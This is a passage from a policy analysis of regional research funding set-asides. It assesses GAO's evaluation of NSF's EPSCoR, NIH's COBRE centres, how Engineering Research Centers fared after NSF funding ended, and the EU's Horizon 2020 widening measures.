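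In that study, universities reported 1,346 tenure-track faculty hired partly with EPSCoR money, of whom 78 percent were still at a university in the same state or territory in 2013. Even among those hired in the 1980s and 1990s, more than 60 percent had stayed. In the three oldest cohorts, these hires made up 4 to 6 percent of science and engineering faculty. They won 10 to 15 percent of NSF funds in the 1980 and 1987 cohorts, and 5 to 10 percent in the 1985 cohort. New hires chosen for their research would probably outperform an average professor anywhere, so this doesn't prove that EPSCoR found better people. But it does suggest that the hiring money brought in researchers who could compete for grants, so the small number of new hires in recent awards looks like a missed opportunity.

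### GAO's estimate and its problems

GAO's study is the closest to a proper test. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a state's funding after it joins with the change over the same years in states that did not join. The data cover 51 jurisdictions from 1972 to 2019, of which 23 were never eligible. In simplified form, the model is:

log(funding) = β × eligible + state effect + year effect + cohort trend + population and income + error

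The state effect controls for permanent differences between states, and the year effect controls for national ups and downs. The cohort trend lets early and late entrants follow separate curves. β is then the effect of becoming eligible, which GAO estimated separately for each cohort and each five-year period.

For states that joined before 2000, β was positive in all eight periods and statistically significant in seven, with values between 0.34 and 0.85. For later entrants, it was slightly positive at first and then slightly negative, and was never distinguishable from zero. The results were similar when GAO compared members with states that had not yet joined, and when it dropped the three jurisdictions that had received the most NSF money before the programme began.

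GAO translates this into a benefit of about $1.2 million a year for an early state (95 percent confidence interval $0.4 million to $1.9 million), or about 4 percent of the $28 million that such a state received in FY 2019. To get the $1.2 million, GAO averaged the eight values of β, divided by five because each period lasts five years, and multiplied by the $8.8 million that an early state received before the programme began. But there is no reason to divide by five, because β already describes the difference in each year of a period. On the usual reading, an average β of 0.66 means that eligibility nearly doubled a state's NSF funding.

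That estimate is too large to believe. For 1980 to 1984, the model implies an increase of 85 percent, or more than $7 million a year for an average early state. Zuckerman and colleagues report that the first awards were worth $3 million over five years, which is less than $2 million a year in 2020 prices. The plain averages also suggest a smaller effect. If an early state had grown only as fast as the states outside EPSCoR, it would have received about $24.6 million in FY 2019, which is $3.4 million less than it did. The model's estimate seems to be much larger because it projects that the early states would otherwise have fallen far behind. That projection depends on trend curves, which for the first entrants are based on eight years of data from before the programme.

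It is also unclear whether the $1.2 million includes EPSCoR awards. GAO writes that an early state received $6.1 million a year from EPSCoR after 2010 and that the estimated gain came on top of this, but also that the NSF funding it analysed included EPSCoR awards. If the awards were included, $1.2 million would be the programme's whole effect, which is less than it paid out. Ordinary NSF grants to these states would then have been lower than without EPSCoR.

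Funding from other federal agencies should be a cleaner test, because it does not come from NSF's programme. GAO found that the early states gained here too, by about $3.4 million a year using the same questionable conversion. The gain first appeared in 1990–1994 and lasted until 2019. It could reflect research capacity that took a decade to build, or it could be mostly reserved money. NIH and other agencies set up their own versions of EPSCoR in the 1990s, and GAO had no data on which states took part in them.

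GAO also treats eligibility as exogenous because NSF sets the rule in advance. But the rule selects states by their past NSF funding, and NSF funding is also the outcome in GAO's model. If a state joined after a period of unusually low funding, its return to normal would look like an effect of EPSCoR. The model's state effects and trends reduce this problem but don't remove it.

The study is more convincing on the contrast between cohorts than on any dollar figure. Zuckerman and colleagues found the same contrast with a different method. GAO suggests that later entrants have had less time, and three of them left after only a few years. Or later entrants may have had less to gain. They entered with an average share more than twice that of the 1980 cohort, and their researchers were already winning NSF grants about as often as researchers elsewhere. If so, each time NSF raised the eligibility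 limit, it added states that the programme could help less.

GAO's regression also showed no significant overall effect on states' own research spending, which some feared would be cut once federal money arrived. In the first five years after joining, though, that spending rose somewhat in the states that joined early and fell in those that joined later.

### Bigger grants rather than better odds

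A state can win more NSF money by having more researchers, submitting more proposals per researcher, succeeding with more of its proposals or getting larger awards. Zuckerman and colleagues measured these separately for the states that joined EPSCoR before 2000. The table gives each figure as a percentage of the level in states outside EPSCoR. It compares 1978–82 with 2008–12 for award sizes, and 1997 with 2008 for the other rows.

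| Early EPSCoR states relative to states outside EPSCoR | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of an NSF award | 53% | 85% |
| Proposals per faculty member | 71% | 90% |
| Success rate of proposals | 84% | 75% |
| Awards per faculty member | 59% | 67% |

Researchers in EPSCoR states applied more often and won much larger grants, but their success rate fell from 28 to 19 percent, while the rate elsewhere fell from 33 to 26 percent. The biggest remaining gap is in the number of researchers leading NSF grants. Between 2008 and 2012, a state outside EPSCoR had about 1,200 of them, and an EPSCoR jurisdiction had about 200. Most of this gap comes from smaller populations and fewer research universities, which research grants can do little to change.

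The National Academies committee found that the success rate of EPSCoR states stayed 3 to 5 percentage points below that of other states from 1990 onwards. There were exceptions, such as Idaho, which doubled its number of proposals without a fall in its success rate. According to GAO, the rate for EPSCoR jurisdictions rose from 20 to 27 percent between FY 2011 and FY 2020. GAO reports this rise alongside its estimates of the programme's effect, but the rate for other states rose slightly more, from 22 to 30 percent. Only the early entrants to the programme narrowed the gap slightly, gaining 9 points.

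The order had reversed by FY 2024, when universities in EPSCoR jurisdictions had a funding rate of 31 percent, compared with 27 percent for all universities, according to the National Science Foundation. Without the EPSCoR universities, the second figure is 26 percent. The difference was about the same in FY 2025, at 24 percent against 19 percent.

Much of this lead, perhaps all of it, comes from EPSCoR's own money. In FY 2024, EPSCoR made 180 new infrastructure awards and co-funded 298 others. Without these, EPSCoR universities won 1,183 awards instead of 1,661, a success rate of 22 percent on 5,335 proposals. That rate is a little too low because the 5,335 still include proposals for infrastructure awards. If a third of those proposals succeeded, removing them all would raise the rate to about 25 percent, just below that of universities elsewhere. The same correction for FY 2025 puts EPSCoR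 universities slightly ahead, at about 21 percent against 19.

So universities in these states now do about as well as others on ordinary proposals, after trailing them for most of the period since 1990. But a funding rate doesn't measure how many researchers a state has or how often they apply. A university that submits only its ten best proposals may have an excellent rate and very little research. NSF's programme officers may also now decide close calls in favour of applicants from EPSCoR states because of the target. NSF says it has given all its staff the means to monitor progress towards its annual spending targets.

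### What universities say changed

Some of the programme's supporters would object that money is too narrow a test. EPSCoR jurisdictions told Zuckerman and colleagues that the programme had prompted universities to open research offices, reward research in promotion decisions and free faculty from some teaching. The number of jurisdictions with a university in the top research category of the Carnegie classification, a standard grouping of US universities, rose from four in 1976 to 20 in 2011. The evaluators could not determine how much of this EPSCoR had caused, and the classification's criteria changed over that period.

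COSMOS's evaluators had visited 14 universities in five states to look for the same changes, and found much less. EPSCoR had helped raise start-up packages for new scientists at six of the 11 universities with data, and it had brought rival campuses into joint projects. But the evaluators could link it to only one promotion of a senior research administrator, and they saw little or no influence on teaching loads or on how universities divided overhead money. Site visits by outsiders seem a better guide than the recollections of people who received the money, though these visits were in the 1990s and the programme has grown much larger since.

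GAO's interviews have the same weakness as the jurisdictions' reports, because all 14 officials it interviewed, across seven jurisdictions, either led EPSCoR projects or ran research at a university that stood to benefit. Most said EPSCoR had helped them hire or keep faculty, and one from Alaska credited it with 37 new faculty and more than $170 million in further grants. The National Academies committee reports that in a 2009 survey by Melkers and Wu, faculty in EPSCoR states were less satisfied than faculty elsewhere with their salaries and with the reputation of their university and department. A survey at one point in time can't show whether they would have been even less satisfied without the programme.

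### Meeting the legal target

NSF has easily met the target that Congress set in 2022. In FY 2024 it had to direct 16 percent of the relevant funds to EPSCoR jurisdictions and reported directing 19.6 percent, or $1,306.13 million. In FY 2025 it reported 20.5 percent against a target of 16.5. These shares are far above the 12.2 percent for the same 28 members in the cohort table, but both sets of figures are correct and are calculated differently. The cohort table averages five years, leaves out infrastructure awards and divides by nearly all of NSF's budget, while the target covers a single year, includes EPSCoR's own awards and uses a smaller total set by law. For FY 2024 NSF also counted one-time money that Congress had provided to carry out the 2022 law.

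NSF's figures imply a total of about $6.7 billion in each year. Without EPSCoR's own payments to the jurisdictions, their share falls to about 15.6 percent in FY 2024, just below the target, and 16.8 percent in FY 2025, just above it. From FY 2024 to FY 2025, EPSCoR's budget shrank from $268 million to $251 million and its co-funding halved, yet the jurisdictions' total rose. The rest of NSF therefore gave them more, even though it made fewer awards overall. This could reflect stronger proposals, the target, or a few large grants. A few grants can change a small state's total a lot. Oklahoma's NSF funding rose by 69 percent over the same period, while South Carolina's fell by 25 percent.

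A separate target covers scholarships, graduate fellowships and postdoctoral awards. NSF barely met it in FY 2024, with 18.6 percent against a target of 18, but a year later it reported 36.8 percent against a target of 20. Research training in these states is very unlikely to have doubled in strength in a year. Part of the jump probably came from another set-aside, a new fellowship for students who earned an honourable mention, but no award, in NSF's main national fellowship competition, on condition that they study in an EPSCoR jurisdiction.

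## Do the funded groups survive when the award ends?

Whether the funded groups survive is better evidence of lasting capacity than a state's share of NSF money. That share can rise because the state's universities grew, even if a centre that EPSCoR paid for closed years ago, and it can stay flat while such a centre thrives.

The fullest American follow-up of groups whose awards have ended covers NSF's Engineering Research Centers (ERCs), which receive NSF money for about ten years and must then find other funding. Nearly four in five were still running at the latest count, though earlier surveys found most of them smaller and less well funded. But ERCs are not a regional set-aside, since universities in every state compete for them. There is less evidence on the groups that regional programmes created, and much of it comes from people whose awards were still running.

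### COBRE's fifteen-year plan

NIH's COBREs have an unusually explicit plan for independence. Phase 1 pays for equipment and junior faculty's projects. In Phase 2 the centre keeps building until it can compete for ordinary grants from NIH and other funders. According to *Center of Biomedical Research Excellence in Matrix Biology*, an article introducing one such centre, Phase 3 mainly keeps open the "cores", the shared laboratories the centre set up earlier, and pays for pilot projects and mentoring.

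The budget tapers to match. The EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *Success Stories* include awards of about $11 million for Phase 1 at the University of Idaho, $11.2 million for Phase 2 at the University of Arkansas and $5.8 million for Phase 3 at the University of Kansas. These are different centres, but if they are typical, the money stays level for ten years, halves for the next five and then stops. By then the junior faculty should have their own grants, so the university only has to fund the cores.

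NIH reorganised the programme in 2026 into awards for development, expansion and sustainability. Centres now in Phase 1 can apply for an expansion award and those in Phase 2 for a sustainability award, but Phase 3 grants simply end. Under the new guidance from NIGMS, the NIH institute that runs the programme, investigators "graduate" only by winning a grant comparable to an R01, NIH's standard multi-year grant for an independent researcher (*PAR-27-055 COBRE-E/S FAQs*). Smaller grants and mentored career awards don't count. Investigators must apply for a qualifying grant by the end of their second year, and nobody can have more than five years of COBRE support.

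The university must also pay at least 51 percent of each investigator's salary and provide laboratory space. It therefore takes on much of the cost at the start, when it still has a reason to please NIH, instead of promising to pay when the award ends.

Other rules make it harder to tell whether a group has become independent. A COBRE may support "at-risk" investigators, who will have no substantial grant in the coming year. That is sensible while NIH grants are so hard to win, but it means that the set-aside can keep a laboratory open. A university can also hold four COBREs at once, and a new one can pay for the use of an existing core, so reserved money may keep a centre's facilities going after the centre ends on schedule.

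The rules can also work against a well-used facility. The new awards exclude clinical trials, so a core facility that supports trials loses its place when its centre moves to the next stage.

Few COBREs have gone long without reserved money. Only centres that began by 2011 could have used the full 15 years of funding by now. The stroke recovery centre at the Medical University of South Carolina, which MUSC (2026) counts among its most successful COBREs, began in 2014 and has funding through 2029. Until a centre's COBRE funding ends, "successful" mostly means that NIH has renewed the award.

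### What EPSCoR awards leave behind

EPSCoR's infrastructure projects reported 38 new faculty hires in FY 2024, or one for every two or three of the 99 active awards, which supported about 1,900 faculty. According to NSF's *Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, the data system behind such figures was new that year and covered only the large statewide awards and the collaborations between states. The system was due to add other types of award, so the increase to 45 hires in FY 2025 may reflect wider coverage.

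The pace of tenure-track hiring is about the same as its past average. Universities reported 1,346 tenure-track hires to Zuckerman and colleagues for the 33 years to 2013, or about 41 a year, and EPSCoR's budget was much smaller for most of that time. The past and current counts aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from universities looking back over decades and the other from current projects. But there is no sign that hiring has grown with the budget.

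These counts can't show whether anything lasted. The total includes a professor hired in 2024 even if he or she left in 2025. Adding up the faculty supported each year would count the same people several times. A professor whose whole laboratory depends on the award also counts the same as one who gets a little help from it. The biggest problem is that NSF collects the data from funded projects, so a group presumably drops out of the system when its award ends, just as the evidence would become useful.

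Zuckerman and colleagues looked back at the hires they counted and found that most had stayed in the same state or territory, but someone can stay and teach after closing the laboratory that EPSCoR paid for. The hires also received a large share of NSF money relative to their numbers, which is better evidence that many of them kept doing research.

Some of the later funding that universities credit to EPSCoR is also reserved money. In GAO's interviews, a South Dakota official said that faculty with EPSCoR support had led three of the five winning proposals in a 2021 competition for the state's own research centres. Researchers in other states presumably could not enter. An Iowa official said the state bought scanners with EPSCoR money to search for groundwater, then used them to attract researchers for a joint project with Kansas, which was itself funded by another EPSCoR award. A first award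 may well lead to a second and then to an open grant, but neither group had yet won an open grant.

The officials mostly judged success by the number of science and engineering degrees and articles. Both can be high in the last year of an award and fall sharply in the next. Some officials also tracked successful grant applications, which would be more useful if they recorded whether the money came from a set-aside.

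As for equipment, Lessard and Duncan (2026), in *Boosting Biomedical Research Capacity*, report that researchers in states eligible for NIH's IDeA programme often can't afford core facility fees, especially at colleges that mainly teach undergraduates. They describe vouchers from INBRE, IDeA's statewide networks, that cover those fees. Reserved money therefore builds a facility and then pays for its use. Vouchers may be a cheap way to keep expensive machines busy. But recorded hours of use, otherwise a good sign of lasting capacity, would be misleading while the vouchers lasted, because the vouchers would be keeping them high.

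### A benchmark from engineering

NSF began funding Engineering Research Centers (ERCs) in 1985 to bring university engineers together with companies on long-term problems. Each centre gets ten years of support (originally eleven) and "graduates" when that support ends. Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the directors of the 33 centres that had graduated by January 2010, and 26 replied. Twenty-seven of the 33 centres were still operating on campus.

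Most surviving centres had smaller budgets than the average centre that still had NSF support. The survivors' median budget was about $2 million a year, though a few very large centres raised the mean to about $6 million. Budgets ranged from $0.3 million to $50 million. In FY 2009, 21 centres that still had NSF support had $160.1 million between them, or about $7.6 million each. A typical survivor therefore ran on roughly a quarter of what an average funded centre had.

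NSF provides only about 40 percent of a funded centre's budget, so losing that money alone would not explain such a gap. Williams and Lewis found that other sponsors became harder to keep. Companies had joined partly because their fees bought a share in research that NSF was mostly paying for, and some were puzzled that NSF would abandon work it had called excellent. Where total funding held up, other federal agencies, companies, states and the university itself had made up the difference. The ERC Association says universities usually contribute $50,000 to $1 million a year.

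Centres cut what other funders would not pay for. They had used NSF's money for long-term basic research, technicians, equipment maintenance, administrators and undergraduates. After the NSF award ended, 60 percent eliminated the post of education director, and many lost the person who dealt with companies. Two-thirds had planned to end their research placements and outreach to schools. Most centres reported more short-term, applied projects, and their leaders spent more time raising money. Among the surviving centres, 47 percent had fewer faculty than before and 40 percent had fewer graduate students. Two of the 27 were down to one or two faculty members and would fail any strict test of whether a group had kept its people and output.

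The centre at the University of Maryland won a state budget line when its NSF funding ended, and faculty still seek appointments there. But the ERC Association reports that the centre has often taken deeper cuts than the academic departments and that its staff has been shrinking.

The survey also has some evidence on what happens when founders leave. About a third of the directors who replied had taken over since graduation, and nearly all of them had already worked in the centre. One director resigned and closed the centre when NSF's money ended. The companies on its advisory board asked the university to find a new director and reopen it, and by 2010 it was healthy again. A regional group without outside supporters like these would probably have stayed closed.

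All six centres that had disappeared came from the first four years of the programme. Many of the early centres spent their last years trying to win a second ERC award, but only three of the nine centres that tried succeeded. Later centres knew that their chances were poor, and NSF had begun to require a self-sufficiency plan with the sixth-year renewal and to reduce its payments in the last two years. This may be why the later centres survived. Williams and Lewis also offer a simpler explanation, that the older centres had had more time to close.

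Later figures give some support to the duller one. The ERC Association's *Status of ERCs by Year* shows that about 77 percent of the 57 centres that had graduated successfully by June 2025 were still self-sustaining. About 13 had therefore been lost, compared with six in 2010. If the two counts use the same definition, at least seven more centres have been lost since 2010, so better planning did not stop the losses. Early planning doesn't seem to be essential for survival, since more than a third of the centres in the 2010 survey had left planning until their last two or three years.

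Three of the 33 centres were in states that had long been EPSCoR members, at Montana State University (biofilms), Mississippi State University (computer simulation) and Clemson University in South Carolina (fibres and films). All three were still active in 2010. The ones that closed were at Columbia, Duke, Purdue, North Carolina State and the University of Colorado, and a centre at MIT merged into its successor. Three is a tiny sample, and at the overall survival rate, any three centres had a better than even chance of all still being open. These three had also beaten applicants from all over the country, which a group that needs a set-aside has usually not done. Still, a strong group can outlive its main grant in a state with little federal research money.

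One director whose centre disbanded questioned whether centres ought to survive at all, arguing that they had already changed engineering education and helped industry, and that many of the industries they served were mature. This is a fair objection to counting closures as failures, especially if the staff moved to other groups on the same campus. It is weaker for a regional programme, which is meant to build lasting research capacity in a particular place.

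### States that left the programme

Five states have outgrown EPSCoR's eligibility limit of 0.75 percent of NSF funding. Iowa lost its eligibility in 2013 and New Mexico in 2018, but GAO records that both regained it when NSF recalculated eligibility in 2019. Missouri, Tennessee and Utah also left and were still out in January 2022. NSF's calculation at that point used funding for FY 2017 to FY 2021, so by this rough measure, all three states' shares presumably stayed above the limit several years after they lost access to the reserved awards.

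EPSCoR deserves little credit for this. Missouri was eligible for only three years and Utah for four, which is too short to build a research system, and both were close to the limit when they joined. All three states also have well over 0.75 percent of the US population, so they could stay above the limit without doing unusually well. The returns of Iowa and New Mexico are just as hard to interpret. NSF changed the formula in 2019, and New Mexico was out for only about a year, which suggests that it came back because of the new rules rather than a sudden decline in its universities.

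Alabama, a member since 1985, would be a better test, but the freeze on membership has kept it in the programme. The freeze also stops former members from rejoining, so the list of eligible states no longer shows whether Missouri, Tennessee and Utah have kept their position.

### Why NSF redesigned its main awards

Until 2024, EPSCoR's main award was Track-1, which gave a state up to $20 million over five years to improve research in fields the state had chosen. NSF made the last of these awards in May 2024 and replaced them with two renewable ones, E-CORE for shared facilities and E-RISE for research teams. The table compares the longest possible funding under each scheme with that of COBRE and the ERCs. The COBRE amounts come from the three awards described earlier, and the ERC amounts come from Williams and Lewis.

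| Award | Longest funding | Yearly amount at its highest | Yearly amount in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track-1 | 5 years | $4 million | $4 million |
| E-CORE, if renewed | 8 years | $2 million | $2 million |
| E-RISE, if renewed | 7 years | $1.75 million | $1.5 million |
| COBRE, all three phases | 15 years | about $2.2 million | about $1.2 million |
| ERC (to 2009) | 10 or 11 years | over $4 million | about $1.4 million |

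A state with one E-CORE and one E-RISE award gets slightly less each year than it did from Track-1, but for seven or eight years instead of five. NSF says it made the change to transform each state's "research ecosystem", in response to legislation and recent studies, including GAO's report and Meek and Nisar's study. NSF does not say that groups were closing when Track-1 money ran out.

The option to renew still looks like an admission that five years was too short. At least two officials GAO interviewed had asked for successful Track-1 projects to be able to get another five years without reapplying from scratch. They had an obvious interest in longer funding, but NSF's pilot study also implies that five years is too short. States could already go from one Track-1 award to the next, as South Dakota did, but they had no simple way to extend a project that was working.

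Splitting the award in two also makes sense given what the ERCs lost. Research teams can apply for ordinary grants, but few funders pay for technicians, administrators and shared services. E-CORE can cover those for up to eight years, after which the university or the state will have to pay. COBRE money falls by about half for the last five years, and ERC payments shrank over the last two, but E-CORE has no taper to prepare them and can pay the full amount until it ends. Most ERC directors accepted that ten years was long enough to establish a centre, but they objected to the sudden end of funding.

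Renewal creates a risk that groups will spend the first award preparing for the second, as the early ERCs did when they chased a new award. NSF has tried to reduce this risk by asking officers from its ordinary programmes to point out activities that could sustain a project after its EPSCoR award ends. It has not lengthened its collaborations between states, which still run for four years, though it describes eight new ones worth $39.9 million as designed to build lasting partnerships. If NSF renews the first E-CORE projects, their funding will end around 2032, so nobody will be able to tell whether the new design works better until the mid-2030s.

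### Who gets counted

Nearly all of this evidence comes from groups that did well enough for someone to study them. NSF had created 54 ERCs by 2009, of which 15 were active and 33 had graduated, leaving up to six in neither group. One or two may be second awards to universities that appear only once in the list of graduates. The rest probably lost their NSF funding early. If all six closed, the survival rate in 2010 was 27 out of 39, or 69 percent instead of 82 percent.

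The distortion could be much larger in a programme with several phases. Suppose NIH starts 100 centres, renews 60 for a second phase and 40 for a third, and 32 of those 40 are still running five years after their money ends. The survival rate is 80 percent among centres that completed the programme, but it may be as low as 32 percent among all the centres that started. Anyone planning a new set-aside needs the second figure, because nobody knows at the outset which groups will win renewal.

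Explanations of why groups survive have the same problem. Williams and Lewis report that 96 percent of the continuing ERCs had involved their faculty in planning for the end of NSF's money, and that most had a supportive university, but they acknowledge having little information about the less successful centres. If the closed centres had involved their faculty just as often, the planning would not explain why the others survived.

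For COBRE, unlike EPSCoR, there is at least a small comparison between winners and unsuccessful applicants. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* compared the publications and grants of two groups of 20 junior faculty at the University of Nevada, Reno, where four COBRE proposals won funding between 2000 and 2014 and four did not. One group had received at least two years of COBRE support, and the university had named the other in the unsuccessful proposals. The university had only 30 to 35 eligible faculty at any time, so it could not be very selective about whom it proposed.

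Even so, the two groups may have differed from the start, because NIH's reviewers could have rejected the four proposals for having weaker faculty. Two of the four funded centres were still in Phase 1, so some of the supported faculty had not yet had to manage without the money. Twenty people in each group is also too few to detect anything but a large effect. If six of the unsupported faculty had won a major grant, 14 of the supported ones would have had to do so for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Detecting a modest effect would take applicants from many universities, and NIH is better placed than any one university to assemble that sample because it reviewed all their proposals.

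## What happens to a region's research when outside money stops?

NSF's data on EPSCoR groups seem to stop when the award ends, and few COBREs have gone long without set-aside money, so there is more evidence from other places that lost support. European regions have lost EU aid, an American development scheme has lost its federal subsidy, and German universities lost scientists and buildings to dictatorship and war. Most of these cases are not very similar to a university research group losing its grant. The closest comparison is the centres the EU has funded in countries with weaker research systems, where the first grants are now running out.

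### Europe's widening measures

The EU funds research through seven-year framework programmes, which give most of their money to the proposals that reviewers rate highest. Horizon 2020 ran from 2014 to 2020 with €76.4 billion, and Horizon Europe has €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later have won little in these competitions. The EU therefore set aside €935 million of Horizon 2020, or 1.2 percent of its commitments, for "widening" measures aimed at those 13 countries, Portugal and Luxembourg. For Horizon Europe, it raised the sum to €2.95 billion and made Greece eligible instead of Luxembourg.

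The largest measure, Teaming, received €390 million to create or upgrade centres of excellence with help from leading institutions abroad. Each centre could get up to €15 million from Horizon 2020 over about seven years, mainly for salaries and overheads, and a government or private backer had to contribute at least as much. European Research Area (ERA) Chairs (€150 million) pay for an eminent researcher and a team at a host university. Twinning (€195 million) links a department with at least two leading institutions for staff exchanges, expert visits and workshops, but doesn't pay for a permanent group. Most of the remainder went to COST, a programme for research networks.

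The European Court of Auditors examined these measures in its special report 15/2022, whose Swedish edition is *Åtgärderna för att bredda deltagandet i Horisont 2020 var väl utformade* (2022). It concentrated on Teaming and ERA Chairs, the two measures most clearly meant to have lasting effects. The auditors studied six Teaming and five ERA Chair projects in depth, using data up to mid-2021, and analysed the matching money for every Teaming project. They chose the eleven projects by judgement, so percentages based on them describe only those projects. No Teaming project had finished, and four ERA Chair projects had only just finished, so the audit mostly covers whether centres were preparing to survive once their EU funding ended.

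### Matching money that came late

Backers had promised €784 million to the 24 Teaming centres then running, about twice what Horizon 2020 was paying. Some 44 percent was to come through the European Regional Development Fund (ERDF), which supports regional economic development and usually paid for buildings and equipment. The rest was to come from national public and private sources, contributions in kind, grants and the centres' own income.

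Much of the money was late. Delays had affected 55 percent of the centres from the first call for proposals and at least 28 percent from the second. One centre signed its Horizon 2020 grant in October 2019 but its ERDF agreement only in June 2021, after the authority in charge had extended the deadline for documents three times and asked for more documents six times. In early 2021, 60 percent of the centres from the 2016 call had not finished building or renovating their premises. Such a centre pays researchers who don't yet have proper laboratories, and has less time to build the record that helps win open competitions.

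The two funds also had different deadlines. Horizon 2020 projects could continue until 2026, but the ERDF would cover only costs incurred by the end of 2023. The European Commission pointed out in its official reply, *Measures to widen participation in Horizon 2020 were well designed* (2022), that large unfinished projects could move into the next ERDF period under certain conditions.

Some promises of matching money were weak. In their letters, national authorities left out the amount, said only that they would consider contributing, or covered every project competing from the country. About a third of the Teaming proposals (36 percent) included matching money that ran beyond the seven-year project, which a centre needs when the grant ends. But the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages the projects, could not check whether anyone paid it after the project closed. The EU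 has since standardised the reporting and stopped counting in-kind contributions.

### Could the centres support themselves?

The auditors judged that most of the projects they studied had an uncertain long-term future. The table shows the share of the more advanced projects that had each problem. The percentages appear to be based on about four projects of each kind.

| Problem | Teaming | ERA Chairs |
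|---|---|---|
| Difficulty in exploiting research results commercially | 50% | 50% |
| No competitive research grants beyond the award itself | 25% | 50% |
| No links established with industry | 50% | 50% |
| Low visibility in European research, in the project's own view | 100% | 75% |

Half of the Teaming projects in the auditors' sample had earned nothing so far, and none was close to its target for commercialising research. A larger survey by REA was somewhat more encouraging. Of the first-call Teaming centres that replied, 80 percent had attracted grants and half had other revenue, though 40 percent had no income of their own except competitive research grants.

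Whether this is bad news depends on what counts as self-supporting. The auditors expected centres to win grants and also to earn money from their results. The European Commission answered that a sustainable centre need not stand alone, and that it is normal for one to go on operating within a university or research institution. The Commission was defending its own programme, but it has a point, since few university departments live on licences and industrial contracts. Three of the four more advanced Teaming projects were already succeeding in open competition for grants while their awards ran, which is a better record than the auditors' overall verdict suggests.

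The harder problem may be what the grants pay for. A centre that received the full €15 million over seven years had about €2.1 million a year, mostly for people. If an open grant brings in €300,000 a year for five years, the centre needs about seven active grants to replace that, or 1.4 wins a year. At a success rate of 18 percent, it would have to submit about eight proposals a year, which a centre with 70 researchers could easily do. But each grant requires new work and may not pay for the technician or administrator whom the Teaming award employed. The Engineering Research Centers had the same problem when NSF's money ended.

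One Teaming project did well in its early phase. Four years after it began in 2017, its new centre had 68 staff from 17 countries and had secured funding for 47 research projects, eight of them through Horizon 2020. The auditors chose it as an example of promising results, so it is presumably better than average.

ERA Chairs provide the only evidence from after the money stopped, and it is mixed. Four of the five hosts had recruited a high-profile researcher from abroad, though relocation, unattractive research careers and legal limits on pay at public institutions made recruitment harder. At three hosts, the chairholder changed during the grant. Two of the four hosts whose grants had ended failed to keep the chairholder afterwards. At one of the other hosts, whose six-year project began in July 2015, the chairholder was still employed, publications in the field had risen by 20 percent and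 the university had opened a technology transfer office.

The work can continue after the chairholder leaves, since a host can appoint a successor and three of the five had made structural changes. But the scheme exists to bring in one outstanding person. If half of these people leave when EU funding ends, hosts need either a permanent post ready for the chairholder or a team that can continue the work without them.

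### What national governments spend

The widening measures addressed every cause of weak research performance that the auditors listed except low national investment, public and private. The EU spent 2.3 percent of its GDP on research and innovation in 2020. None of the 15 eligible countries reached that average, and only Slovenia and Czechia spent more than 2 percent. When a Teaming award ends, the centre has to compete for national funding, which is scarce in most of these countries.

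For this reason the auditors put most of the responsibility on national governments. Ivana Maletić, who led the audit, calls EU support "not a miracle pill" in the press release (European Court of Auditors, *Closing the EU's innovation gap*, 2022). The link between national spending and success in EU competitions is only a correlation, and richer countries would probably have more of both. But the practical argument for national responsibility doesn't depend on that link, because somebody has to pay the permanent salaries.

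The awards were also concentrated, with more than 60 percent of the Horizon 2020 Teaming projects in four countries. Cyprus had six, while five eligible countries had none. Six centres whose grants end within a few years of each other will all turn to the same small national budget, so the countries that won the most awards may have the hardest time supporting their centres afterwards.

The eligible countries' share of all EU research money did rise. According to the European Court of Auditors, it went from 5.5 percent in the previous framework programme to 7.2 percent in Horizon 2020, a gain of 1.7 points, or 1.1 points without the widening money. Part of even the smaller gain came from the fall in the United Kingdom's share from 15.5 to 11.5 percent. If the United Kingdom and the widening money are both excluded, the eligible countries' share of the money going to EU countries grew from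 about 7.4 to 8.5 percent, an increase of about a seventh.

### Since the audit

The EU funded more centres before knowing how the first ones would fare. Roffi (2025), in a presentation for a Croatian information day, counts 24 Teaming centres with €390 million in total from Horizon 2020 and 27 with €383 million from Horizon Europe. The 24 exclude one of the first 11 centres, which was terminated. Reviewers now examine each centre's plans for long-term self-sufficiency at every review.

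In *How Widening measures could be improved in the next framework research programme*, a viewpoint published by the research-policy news service Science|Business, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory argues that the centres need long-term support to stay active and competitive after their first grants end. The laboratory is not neutral, since it works with such centres and wants the next framework programme to fund them for longer. But nobody seems to expect the centres to manage without further help.

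A new EU scheme, described on the European Research Executive Agency's *Teaming Synergies* page, funds collaboration among existing and future centres to help them become sustainable. The 2026 call closed on 24 September with a budget of €7 million, and applicants should hear the outcome by 15 December. Spread over some 50 centres, that would be about €140,000 each, which might pay for two researchers for a year. The money can help centres learn from each other, but it can't cover their running costs. It also delays the date at which anyone can call them independent, because the count of years without reserved funding starts again with each award.

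Participation has continued to improve. Science|Business reports that the interim evaluation of Horizon Europe found that the 15 widening countries' share of funding rose from 9 percent under Horizon 2020 to 14 percent in the new programme's first three years. The 9 percent is higher than the auditors' 7.2 because the list of widening countries now includes Greece, which had won 2.5 percent, and no longer includes Luxembourg, which had won 0.3.

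Some of this rise was automatic. British researchers took 11.5 percent of Horizon 2020 funding but could draw very little EU money in those three years, because the UK joined Horizon Europe only in 2024. Removing them from the earlier total would lift the widening countries' share from 9.4 to about 10.6 percent, and the larger widening budget might add another point. The remaining rise, roughly half, may be a gain in open competition. Ivana Didak of the Guild, an association of research universities, asked for a breakdown by part of the programme, especially for the European Research Council. The council's grants would be a much better test of that gain, because they go to individual researchers on merit and none are reserved for any country.

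Success rates in the widening countries have come close to the EU average. The Brussels Times' *EU funding in research generates economic growth, says new report* gives them an average of 18 percent for 2021 to 2024, against 20.3 percent for the EU as a whole, with Slovenia, Czechia, Hungary and Estonia near the average. Science|Business' *New report points to ‘effective’ Widening funding schemes* (2025) describes an expert study for the Commission that found a "gradual and tangible impact" from the schemes, though large gaps remained in south-eastern Europe. Like NSF's figures for states, these findings don't show whether a particular centre will still exist in ten years.

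### Regions that lost EU aid

The ERDF money behind many Teaming centres comes from a much larger system of aid for poorer regions, and economists have studied what happens when a region drops out of it. The top tier, called Objective 1 from 1989 and later renamed Convergence, covered regions with GDP per person below 75 percent of the EU average.

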